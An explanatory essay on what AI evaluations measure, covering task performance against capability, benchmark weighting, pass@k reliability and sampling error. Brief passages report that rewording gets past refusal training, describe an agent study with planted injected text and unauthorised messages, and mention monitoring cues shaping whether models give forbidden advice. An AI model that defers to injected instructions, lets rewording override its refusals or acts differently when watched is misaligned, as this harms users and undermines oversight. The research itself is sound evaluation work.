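# Task performance or general capability: what AI evaluations should measure

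## Two things an AI evaluation can try to measure

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. The system is usually a model, a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The best-known kind is the large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The evaluator gives the model questions or problems, called items. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is most often the percentage of items the model got right. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, is a benchmark of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

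Taken strictly, a score records something that has already happened: on this occasion, this model answered this many of these items correctly. Few people care about that for its own sake. They want the score to stand for something wider, and there are two candidates. One is task performance, which is how well the model does on a stated kind of work under stated conditions. The other is a capability, such as reasoning or spatial navigation: a property of the model that would explain its results on many tasks and predict its results on tasks nobody has tried. (What kind of property that could be is itself in dispute.)

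Suppose a medical clinic wants a model to read incoming letters and send each one to the right department. An evaluator measuring task performance will collect letters like the ones the clinic receives, in roughly the same proportions, and count how many the model routes correctly. An evaluator who wants to know how well the model understands written text will instead vary the difficulty of the text while holding everything else as steady as possible, and may well include passages that no clinic would ever see. Even an excellent routing test could provide almost no information about how well the model understands text.

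Problems arise when someone uses a score from one kind of test as evidence for the other kind of claim. This is easy to do with many benchmarks because their designers never decided which kind of claim the test should support. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, give the example of MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark meant to test general understanding and reasoning. A single item may require factual recall, command of language and several sorts of reasoning at once, so when a new model scores higher, it is unclear which of these has improved.

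### An older division, and why language models do not fit it

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, contrasted task performance with general capability in a lecture to a Spanish summer school. *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) compares two definitions of the field. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, defined it as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". Marvin Minsky, another founder, defined it in 1968 as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) then explains what each definition implies for testing, and the journal version, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016), includes the contrast in its subtitle.

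On McCarthy's definition, evaluators should measure a machine's intelligence. In practice, nearly everyone followed Minsky and checked whether the machine did the task. As a result, machines solved the tasks without being intelligent, which Hernández-Orallo called an anomaly. He did not think this was all bad, since a system with one function often performs it more predictably than a person would. But it makes scores harder to interpret. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, so much of the chess knowledge came from the research team that one could as well say the team beat him with the help of a powerful computer.

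He recommended task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. (Most later writers call ability "capability".) The builder of a driverless car knows what the car is for, but the builder of a household assistant does not know what its owners will ask of it, and can only try to give it broadly useful reasoning, learning and verbal abilities. He defined an ability as a property of an individual that allows it to do well over a range of information-processing tasks. The ability is necessary but not sufficient for those tasks, as spatial ability is for driving.

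Hernández-Orallo acknowledged that the second kind of evaluation was immature. Abilities are constructs, properties that nobody can observe directly, and tests that measure them in people may not measure them in machines. In 2003, two researchers wrote a program of under a thousand lines that averaged about 96 on a dozen IQ tests, close to the human average. They had written it for particular types of question they had already seen, and they said themselves that it was not intelligent. Later in his paper, Hernández-Orallo also softened the contrast between the two kinds of evaluation. Merging two classes of task produces a broader class, which corresponds to a more general ability, so specific tasks and general abilities lie at two ends of one hierarchy. On this view, an ability is little more than success over a very wide class of tasks, which is a weaker notion than the hidden cause of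 success that other writers mean.

Sorting evaluations by the kind of system was workable in 2014, when almost every system in use did one job. It is harder with language models, because the same model drafts contracts, writes software and translates. By Hernández-Orallo's rule, such a model needs ability-oriented evaluation, but a clinic that buys it to route letters wants to know how well it does that one task. The rule therefore leads to opposite choices depending on whether the evaluator applies it to the system or to its use.

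Even specialised systems can be difficult to evaluate by task performance alone. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) argue in *Just aware enough* that many of these systems work among other agents, in changing surroundings, and could not do even their one task without more general abilities. Including those changes in the test seems to answer the objection, but only for changes the evaluator can list beforehand.

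John Burden, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, keeps the contrast but drops the rule about which systems need which test. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance-oriented from capability-oriented evaluation by what the evaluator reports. If a system is tested on a set of mazes, a performance-oriented report gives the percentage it solved, while a capability-oriented report gives a property of the system, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve. Burden allows that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but if the mazes were trivial then neither is any good, and two systems that both score 99% may still differ greatly in ability. The reported capability, unlike the percentage, should stay the same when the mix of easy and hard mazes changes.

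### One model, two scores

The clinic example can illustrate that last condition if we call letters about one matter easy and letters about several matters hard. The model routes 90% of easy letters and 30% of hard ones correctly. At the clinic, 80 of every 100 letters are easy, so the model routes 72 easy letters and 6 hard ones correctly and scores 78%. At a specialist hospital, only 20 of every 100 letters are easy, so the same model routes 18 easy letters and 24 hard ones correctly and scores 42%.

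Hernández-Orallo's notation locates the difference. He writes average performance as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where π is the system, M is the set of items, μ is one item, R is the result on that item, E marks the result to expect on average if the evaluator repeated the run, and p(μ) is the weight of the item in the test. Between the clinic and the hospital, the model's expected results on each kind of letter are the same and only the weights p differ. If w is the share of easy letters, this model's score is 30 + 60w per cent, so whoever picks the mix can obtain any figure from 30% to 90%.

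The 78% and 42% therefore each describe the model together with a particular mix of letters. The underlying figures of 90% and 30% come closer to describing the model alone, because they stay the same when the mix changes. In *Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues say the key difference between the two notions is that the distribution of examples affects performance but not capability. For example, a person who can handle simple negation still has that capability when a test is full of double negatives.

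But the pair of percentages is not yet a measure of capability either, because someone chose where to divide easy letters from hard ones, and each percentage is an average over the letters on one side of that line. The model would score below 30% at a hospital whose hard letters were more difficult. To measure capability, the evaluator would need a difficulty scale that holds across tests, and would need to find the region on it where the model begins to fail. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) offer an analogy in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They argue that knowing a high jumper clears any bar up to two metres is far more useful for prediction than knowing the jumper cleared 85% of all attempts, which means little without the heights of the bars. They grant that the analogy is simplistic. Their jumper clears everything below a certain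 height and fails above it, whereas the letter-routing model gets some hard letters right and some easy ones wrong.

The 78% figure is the one the clinic needs, because its letters arrive in that mix. The figure's dependence on the test is a problem only for someone who wants to apply it elsewhere. Models can also differ in ways the figure doesn't show. Suppose a second model correctly routes 85% of easy letters and 50% of hard ones.

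| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy letters | 90% | 85% |
| Hard letters | 30% | 50% |
| Clinic (80% easy) | 78% | 78% |
| Specialist hospital (20% easy) | 42% | 57% |

The clinic has no reason in these scores to prefer either model. The hospital has a strong one.

### From item results to a decision

A score usually reaches a decision through several claims, each wider than the one before:

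1. The model routed 78 of these 100 letters correctly.
2. It would route about 78% of letters of this kind correctly.
3. It has a certain level of some capability, say reading comprehension.
4. It will do acceptably on other tasks that call for that capability, for instance summarising case notes, which nobody has tested.
5. The clinic should let it do that work.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, draws a distinction that is easy to overlook between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider universe of similar items. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy must also account for chance in which items were included in the benchmark.

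Jo and Wilson argue that the third claim, about capability, is always an inference, because treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. The choice of theory can change the result. Under a family of statistical models that estimate ability and item difficulty together, two systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates because they failed on different items. A poor score also does not prove that a model lacks a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully, and a model can have a capability but fail to display it on some occasion.

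The fourth claim is a prediction, which Burden considers the purpose of evaluation. Universities use standardised tests in admissions because they expect the results to predict how applicants will do once they arrive. The fifth claim also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Misrouting a letter about chest pain does more harm than recommending a bad film, so the same result may justify one deployment and not another.

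Some evaluators don't need the whole chain. If the clinic only wants to route its letters, it can go straight from the second claim to a decision about that work, provided next year's letters resemble this year's. It needs the third and fourth claims when it wants to use the model for a task it has not tested.

Validity is how well these steps hold up. Shepard (2016), an education researcher, quotes the definition shared by the main American professional bodies for educational and psychological testing: validity is how far theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. Calling a benchmark valid therefore makes sense only if the interpretation and use are specified. The clinic's 78% may be a valid basis for predicting how the model will route the clinic's own letters, a poor basis for predicting how it will route letters at the hospital, and no basis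 for a claim about reading comprehension without further evidence.

### The case for each target

The case for measuring task performance is that most decisions concern a particular job, and a test that samples the job requires the fewest assumptions. Testers don't have to settle what reasoning is, for example. Hernández-Orallo himself thought task-specific evaluation was the right kind for engineering, medicine and military devices. Jo and Wilson give the example of an algorithm that detects a rare disease. It is useful to the extent that it finds the disease when present and avoids false alarms when not, in the population where doctors will use it. That purpose also determines the scoring rule. Plain accuracy would mislead, because a program that called every patient healthy would be right nearly every time. NIST (2026) took the same approach with the TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing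 real-world impact that it announced in August and designed to be adapted to each application.

One reason to measure capability is that, as Prunty and colleagues point out, an organisation can test only a fraction of what a system will meet, and live work is likely to bring combinations of demands that no test contained. The problem is severe for general systems because users can combine tasks at will. Burden's example is solving an equation in Latin verse. The number of test items needed for a given coverage therefore grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary. Knowing why a model fails also has a practical use. If the clinic's staff can recognise a letter that concerns several matters, they can handle those letters themselves and leave the model the easy ones, where it is right 90% of the time. They could not have worked this out from the overall figure of 78%.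 Prunty and colleagues even argue that a weaker system whose failures are predictable is easier to deploy than a stronger one whose failures are not.

The researchers' method is more modest than that argument. They asked 410 employees how important each capability was to their work, rather than how much of it the work demands. The resulting suitability scores therefore cannot establish that a model is good enough for a job, and the researchers offer them as a way to choose what to pilot. For now, the capability approach still ends with testing the model on tasks.

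Many evaluators want to measure both. Meertens and colleagues require an evaluation to predict task performance and also generalise to abilities, so that people can compare very different systems. Others use "capability" for both. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a scheme for documenting evaluations, defines capabilities as "cognitive or functional competencies", which can correspond either to constructs from cognitive science or to practical task requirements. NAAIMES is an international network whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance for outside testers, *Best Practice* (2026), describes capability evaluations as tests of performance on certain tasks. One of its examples of what to measure is the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, which is close to a task. Another is "mathematical reasoning", which it calls an abstract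 concept that nobody can measure directly. The guidance asks testers to consider whether they want to measure a real-world outcome or an abstract concept, but it does not cover how to interpret the results.

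## What it means for a model to have a capability

Addition is a good case for comparing definitions of capability, because nobody disputes the right answer. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on adding pairs of random numbers between 1 and 100 digits long. The researchers gave each model 100 sums at each length and told it to write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. The one exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could write and run code.

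It is unclear whether to say that the other models can add. They get short sums right far too often for it to be luck. But they become less accurate as the numbers get longer, whereas a child who has learned the method can apply it to numbers of any length, given enough time and paper. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, reported that researchers had no agreed definition of "capability". It warned that some apparently contradictory findings may only reflect different uses of the word.

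### Succeeding when the model tries

In a long-standing philosophical analysis of human abilities, a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapted this idea to models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model can do X if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to. Background conditions are the circumstances of the test, such as the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing each word of the output.

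One success is not enough to show that a model has a capability. A program that ignores its input and prints random symbols will eventually print the right answer to any sum, but nobody would say it can add. Evidence for an ability should therefore grow stronger the more reliably the model succeeds.

The second requirement is to distinguish competence from performance, since someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may still get it wrong in a badly lit room. Test conditions can also greatly affect how well a model performs. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions right when set to reason minimally before answering, and 98.4% of the same kind of additions right when set to reason maximally. Harding and Sharadin would treat the lower figure as reflecting performance under poor conditions.

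For comparisons, they likewise recommend testing each model under the conditions that suit it best. The choice of conditions can change which model scores higher. In the addition results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 82.2% to 76.6% with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5 won by 98.4% to 91.0% with maximal reasoning. *AI-rithmetic* takes nearly the opposite view on prompts, arguing that an intelligent system should not depend much on how a user words a request if the intent is clear.

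The third requirement is that success must not be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer every question with 57, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without adding the numbers. Memorisation is the realistic version of this problem, since a model trained on the test answers can score well without the ability the test was meant to detect.

Harding and Sharadin rule such cases out with the word "tries". They do not mean that a model has a will. A model tries to add, in their sense, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding, and not at something else such as repeating a number. They propose a two-part check:

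- A change that matters to the task should change the output. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding should give a different answer.
- A change that does not matter should leave the output alone. "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should still get 57.

The model that prints 57 on instruction fails the first part of the check. A model that was asked for a random number between 50 and 60 and happened to print 57 would fail the second. An output can pass both parts and still be wrong, because a model can try and fail. The evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the check, and measures how often the rest are right. The model has the ability if it is reliable under at least one set of conditions.

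This procedure can misjudge how well a model adds long numbers. Suppose a model usually gets a digit or two wrong when it adds 60-digit numbers, and the errors fall in different places each time. Rewording the question will then change the output, so by the second part of the check the model was not trying to add. The evaluator discards most of the errors, keeps most of the correct answers, and concludes that the model adds 60-digit numbers reliably. The two-part check alone cannot distinguish a failed attempt at addition from no attempt, though Harding and Sharadin advise caution when few outputs pass it and allow other tests of whether a model is trying, including ones that examine its internal workings.

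People add from right to left, carrying as they go, but a language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to commit to the leading digits before it has worked out the carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that models rely on a simple heuristic that works fairly well for two numbers and much worse for four, where carries are harder to anticipate. Harding and Sharadin accept that a shortcut that always gave the right answer would be a way of having the ability. This heuristic sometimes gives wrong answers, and its failures are much more obvious if "adding" includes adding several numbers at once. The evaluator has to decide what "adding" includes before applying Harding and Sharadin's definition, and the verdict on these models depends partly on that decision.

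The conditional is most useful for refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but rewording a request often gets past the training. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training mostly changes how often a model tries, and doesn't change what it would do if it tried. They admit that a model that no prompt could get to try is a difficult case. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. They suggest also requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable chance of producing it. Under that requirement, whether a model has an ability depends partly on how likely it is to act, a factor that the condition "if it tried" was meant to exclude.

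### A property like fragility

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that capabilities are what philosophers call dispositions, properties that consist in what would happen under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. They start from physical objects instead of human action. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. On their account, features of the system and the task must jointly cause the result, and systems can have a capability to different degrees.

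They write the quantity to measure as

p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour of interest, here a correct sum; π stands for the features of the situation that affect it; and θ stands for the properties of the system. The expression is the probability of v given π and θ. An evaluator holds the system fixed, varies π, and records how the probability changes. Nobody needs to know what θ is in detail, just as an engineer can find the force that breaks a glass without a theory of its molecular structure.

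For arithmetic, they suggest that π might include the number of steps, the number of digits and the complexity of the carrying. The evaluator has to measure these features without looking at which sums the models fail, because otherwise "difficult" would only mean "models get it wrong". They make a related complaint about some statistical methods that estimate difficulty from results. Plotting a model's success rate against these features gives a curve, or a surface if several features vary. The evaluator can summarise it by a threshold, such as the greatest length at which the model still succeeds 95% of the time.

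On this account, whether a model can add has no yes-or-no answer, and it is more useful to describe where the model begins to fail. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) did roughly this by plotting the accuracy of four models against the number of digits, with up to 100 sums at most lengths. Such a curve is still incomplete, because 9,999,999 + 1 requires a long chain of carries and 4,000,000 + 3,000,000 requires none, though both contain seven-digit numbers. With random digits, each point averages over sums that place quite different demands on the model.

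Voudouris and colleagues strongly criticize the use of benchmark averages as measures of capability, and they illustrate the problem with an analogy to temperature. Suppose a model scores 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, and its developer reports this as its mathematical capability. Now imagine people who want to know how hot some tea is but have no theory of heat. They dip in several glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with one mark on it, then a piece of chocolate, then their own hands. They record whether each liquid passed its mark, whether the chocolate melted and which people pulled their hands away. Five of the eight indicators react, so they report that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The number would tend to be higher for hotter tea, but it depends on which objects they happened to use, and nobody could use it to predict how the tea would affect a ninth object.

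The comparison is a good argument against treating an average as a capability, but a much weaker one against using the average to measure performance, as the clinic did with its 78%.

A harder problem for the dispositional account is finding π. Digits are easy to count, but nobody has an equally good measure of what makes a negotiation or a legal argument difficult for a language model. Voudouris and colleagues concede that AI has no mature theory of what makes tasks difficult, and they call finding one the central scientific challenge. They point out that early thermometer research made progress even with false theories of heat, because researchers stated their assumptions and could correct them.

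If they succeed, evaluators could estimate capabilities that nobody should test directly. Engineers infer a material's strength from loads well below its breaking point, and evaluators might similarly study harmless tasks that share their structure with a task such as synthesizing a dangerous chemical. This would work only if the curve continued in the same way outside the tested range. With the addition heuristic, for example, a curve fitted to sums of two numbers might not predict performance on sums of four.

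### Capabilities and propensities

A system may fail to do something because it is too hard or because the system is not inclined to do it. Voudouris and colleagues separate these causes by dividing the features in π into demands, which make success more or less difficult, and incentives, which make the behaviour more or less attractive. They call a disposition that varies with demands a capability and one that varies with incentives a propensity. The number of digits is a demand. When a user asks for forbidden advice, the apparent urgency of the request and any sign of monitoring are incentives, because they affect whether the model gives the advice but not whether it knows it.

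Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add that more of a capability never lowers a model's chance of success, whereas a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, a model might choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An overcautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will go for the $500, so both miss the best option. The researchers therefore give each task a lower and an upper limit on the propensity that leads to success. If the upper limit is infinite, their formula becomes a standard one for capability. In tests on six families of models, they predicted results better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

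This is close to Harding and Sharadin's distinction between success and trying, and it is also meant to stop evaluators from recording a refusal as an inability. Harding and Sharadin remove refusals before judging the ability, though they also recommend reporting how often a model tries when that matters. Voudouris and colleagues instead treat the inclination as a second quantity to measure, with its own response curve.

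Some conditions don't fit easily under either heading. GPT-5's reasoning setting doesn't make a sum harder or give the model any obvious reason to give a wrong answer, but it changed the success rate by more than 20 points. Voudouris and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that deliberation time and access to tools may each define further kinds of disposition.

### Capability as expected performance

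Many researchers take a deflationary view, on which "capability" is shorthand for expected performance over a stated range of tasks under stated conditions, and there is no further property for the evaluator to find. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) explicitly defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, partly to avoid the assumptions from biology that come with words like "intelligence".

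Jo and Wilson think most evaluators hold the view without saying so, since they report an average and call it a capability. They trace the habit to classical test theory, an approach from the early 20th century in which

observed score = true score + random error

and a test-taker's true score is what repeated testing would average out to. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes a more demanding version, which names the inputs over which a model reliably does the right thing. A claim about addition would then have the form "this model matches addition for all pairs of whole numbers up to 20 digits". An average of 90% would not establish that claim, because the errors might all fall in one part of the range.

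On the deflationary view, nobody has to define trying or find a theory of difficulty, and there is no point in arguing about whether a model "really" adds once everyone knows how often it is right and on which sums. Jo and Wilson report that engineers might also defend a simple average as easy to compute and communicate, and tolerate some vagueness about what it measures if it correlates with results people care about. They reply that anyone who averages has already decided which variation is meaningful and which is noise. Classical test theory assumes that errors are random and so cancel out over many items. But the wording of a question shifts models' answers systematically, so a thousand sums in one wording can give a very precise estimate of success under that wording that is still a poor estimate of success under others.

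The view also makes it hard to explain anything. If a model's capability at 20-digit addition just is its success rate on 20-digit sums, then citing the capability merely repeats the success rate in other words. Nor does the definition provide a reason to expect success at 21 digits, or on an invoice. People do expect it, and usually with good reason, but they are assuming that something about the model carries over from one case to the next. (Whether that something has to exist before a test can measure it is a separate dispute about validity.)

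The difficulty is clear when one model has memorised the answers to a fixed set of sums and another works them out, since both have the same expected performance on that set. A defender of the deflationary view can correctly reply that testing a wider range of sums would distinguish them. But knowing to test new sums of the same kind requires some idea of how adding differs from remembering. One way to settle the matter would be to examine the model's internals. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* also describes an account on which a model can add if some circuit within it performs addition, even if that circuit is seldom active, though technical problems limit the account's use in practice.

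### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting a particular 60-digit sum right, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is 65%. The chance of ten successes is one in ten billion. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes measures of both kinds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that they all do. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, then for a single task

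pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |

Whether the 10% model "can" do the sum depends on the definition. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, would say it can. They use "accuracy" for success on a single attempt and "capability" for whether a correct answer is among the outputs the model might realistically produce. Because a language model gives every possible output at least a tiny probability, they need a cut-off, which they typically set between 0.1% and 1% per attempt. Without one, even the program that prints random symbols would count as capable of any task. Harding and Sharadin would say the model can't do the sum, at least under these conditions, because 10%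 is not reliable success. Voudouris and colleagues would treat the 10% as one point on the curve.

A model can also improve by one definition but not by the other. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 50% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its average is 30%, and with ten attempts at each question it solves about 83% of them. After training, it gets the first right 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average has risen to 45%, but with ten attempts it now solves only half the questions. Kim and colleagues found a milder form of this in a small model that they trained on mathematics by rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 62.6% to 74.8%, with no gain in capability as they define it. The training had improved its accuracy on questions that it already answered correctly some of the time. Of the questions it had solved only one to four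 times in 256 attempts, a sixth dropped to zero correct answers.

If a model fails all 256 attempts at a task, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%, but this does not prove that it cannot do the task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about small samples. It adds that pass@k describes the current model and does not put an upper bound on what the model could do after further training.

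The gap between the two measures can be large in current systems. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 came first for tasks solved at least once, with 93.89%, but it solved only 17.60% on all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5 came first on that stricter measure, with 47.53%. Kimi-K3 would be very useful where a program can check each answer and discard the bad ones, but its inconsistency would be alarming in a system that pays invoices.

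Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, distinguished capability loss from reliability loss in agents working in awkward surroundings. They took tasks in a simulated set of nine apps and ran each one in a clean version and in a version with up to four planted hazards. The hazards were a message from someone with no authority asking for a change to the task, text in a record asking for an unrelated action, a request to alter an app that the task did not involve, and an error that left unclear whether an action had gone through. They counted it as a capability loss if an agent no longer solved a task on any attempt, and as a reliability loss if it solved the task on only some attempts.

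Thirteen models attempted each task four times, and all of them lost more capability than reliability when hazards were added. GPT-5.6 sol solved 92.5% of clean tasks on a single attempt, but only 29.5% with the hazards present and 44.0% when allowed four attempts at those harder tasks. It also became less consistent, as the gap between the share of tasks it solved at least once and the share it solved every time grew from 9 to 27 points.

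An agent with a 10% chance of success will fail all four attempts about 66% of the time, so some of the capability losses may be reliability losses, which more attempts would reveal. "Capability loss" may also be the wrong name for some failures. Suppose the user asks the agent to set a particular new password, a friend emails to suggest another, and the agent uses the friend's. The agent can clearly change a password. Harding and Sharadin would say that it was no longer trying to do what the user asked, and on the dispositional account the email revealed a propensity to defer to the wrong person. The agent has lost a capability only on the deflationary view, where the capability in question is completing this task in a world with such emails. The message from someone without authority was the most damaging hazard on average, with agents losing 42.2% of the tasks they had passed in the clean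 version, so much of the damage may come from misplaced deference. Failing to check whether an action went through looks more like a lack of skill. The user gets the wrong result in either case, but a developer would need to fix different things.

### Choosing the system to measure

In *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate on long sums when it could run code. The model wrote the program and ordinary software did the adding. An evaluator could say that the model can add, that the model and the software together can add, or that the model can write a program that adds. These claims differ, and the evaluator has to choose between them before giving a score.

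Voudouris and colleagues list several things that could have a capability: the trained model alone, the model with the instructions and safety filters it is deployed with, the model in ongoing interaction with users, and the whole product with its search and fact-checking tools. They compare the problem to a glass in a protective box, which is harder to break even though the glass itself is just as fragile. If someone drops the box and the glass survives, they have tested the glass and the box together.

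Harding and Sharadin define a model narrowly, as the mathematical function that takes in a sequence of text fragments and gives a score to each possible next fragment. They count everything else as background conditions, including the procedure that picks a fragment from the scores. They regard this as largely a convention, and suggest that whatever stays the same in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. However, the convention affects whether a model counts as able to add. By their definition, a model has an ability if it succeeds under some set of background conditions, so if access to a code interpreter is one of those conditions, the bare model can add 100-digit numbers. To avoid that conclusion, the evaluator must count the model and the interpreter together as a new system, which Harding and Sharadin recommend when the surrounding software becomes complex.

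Their boundary gives a clearer result for safety filters. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the product could not produce one, but the model inside it still could. They call what the product can do a deployment-specific ability and what the model can do a generic one. A customer will mostly care about the product, but someone worried about theft of the model also needs to know about the generic ability, because a thief could run the model without the filter.

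A prompt can make it hard to tell whether a model already had a capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that can add and is given a prompt that fully explains how to multiply by repeated addition. If the model then multiplies correctly, the prompt may have brought out an ability it already had or taught it a new one, and there is no accepted way to tell which. Harding and Sharadin treat further training as producing a different model, but they add that if very little training is enough to bring out a behaviour, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

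Evaluators can at least report how a model performs with different numbers of attempts and different amounts of interaction. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends pass@k to pass@(k,T), where k is the number of attempts and T is the maximum number of interactions with tools or other parts of the environment in each attempt. At T = 0, the model must answer from what it has learned. Varying k and T separately shows how much the model gains from more attempts and from more interaction. For long addition, a code interpreter should help far more than extra attempts.

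A model's contribution is harder to isolate when people are part of the system being tested. In an uplift test, evaluators measure how much an AI system improves a group's performance at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network. Voudouris and colleagues point out that the result depends on the team's size, motivation and prior knowledge of how to get around a model's safeguards. Sorting participants by cybersecurity skill does not remove these influences, so the same model could look dangerous or useless depending on the team.

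## Measuring performance on a defined set of tasks

An evaluator who wants to know how well a model does one kind of work can leave most of these disputes alone. Other decisions remain, and they come in roughly this order:

1. Define the population of tasks, for example all the letters that reach the clinic in a year.
2. Draw a sample from it.
3. Fix the conditions, including the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and any human help.
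4. Score the results by a stated rule.
5. Generalise to that population under those conditions, and no further.

### Choosing the tasks and their weights

The score estimates average performance, which in Hernández-Orallo's formula depends on the weight p given to each task. Someone has to choose those weights, because nothing about the model determines them. The obvious choice for the clinic is to weight each kind of letter by how often it arrives, though it might reasonably give more weight to letters about chest pain.

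There is no obvious way to weight tasks that represent a whole economy. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compares AI systems by the economic value they produce per unit of energy, using tasks from 44 occupations. It weights each occupation by combining its sector's share of GDP with the occupation's share of employment in that sector. The weights exclude wages because the dollar value of each task already includes them, and counting them twice would give high-paid occupations extra influence. This is sensible, but someone who cared about how people spend their working day might weight by hours instead and could rank the systems differently.

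### What a sample can establish

Suppose the clinic tests a model on 100 letters and the model routes 70 of them correctly. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's score and the score on the whole population. If s is the share correct and n is the number of letters, it is

√(s(1 − s)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% range is two standard errors either side, so the figure for all the clinic's letters could easily be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Halving the error takes four times as many letters. A second model that scored 75% on another 100 letters might be no better than the first. Many evaluators ignore this. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, in which only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

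The calculation covers only sampling error, and it assumes that the test items were drawn at random. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) give three conditions that together are enough to justify using a benchmark score to estimate performance on new tasks of the same kind. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out contamination (the model having trained on them). Each item must be a separate random draw from one fixed population, and there must be enough items to make the error acceptably small.

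The second condition is the hardest to meet at the clinic. If 20 of the 100 letters concern one patient's long dispute with an insurer, they are not 20 separate draws, and the real error is larger than 4.6 points. Last year's letters are also not a draw from next year's, when the clinic may be using a new referral form. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that nobody can test this condition directly, and that weaker versions of all three conditions are sometimes enough, though they often widen the margin of error.

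Even a careful attempt to sample the same population twice can fail. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to measure progress in image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt it in 2019 by following the original collection method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, which Recht and colleagues attributed to subtle differences in how the two sets were gathered. The order of the models hardly changed, however, and other image datasets have given similar results. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more firmly than claims about how often a model will be right. It can therefore help someone choose between models, but not judge whether the best one is good enough.

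### The museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that benchmarks should stick to defined tasks because they cannot measure anything more general. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The rooms follow no system (one is for carrots, another for tall things), and the last door, marked "Everything Else", opens onto the street.

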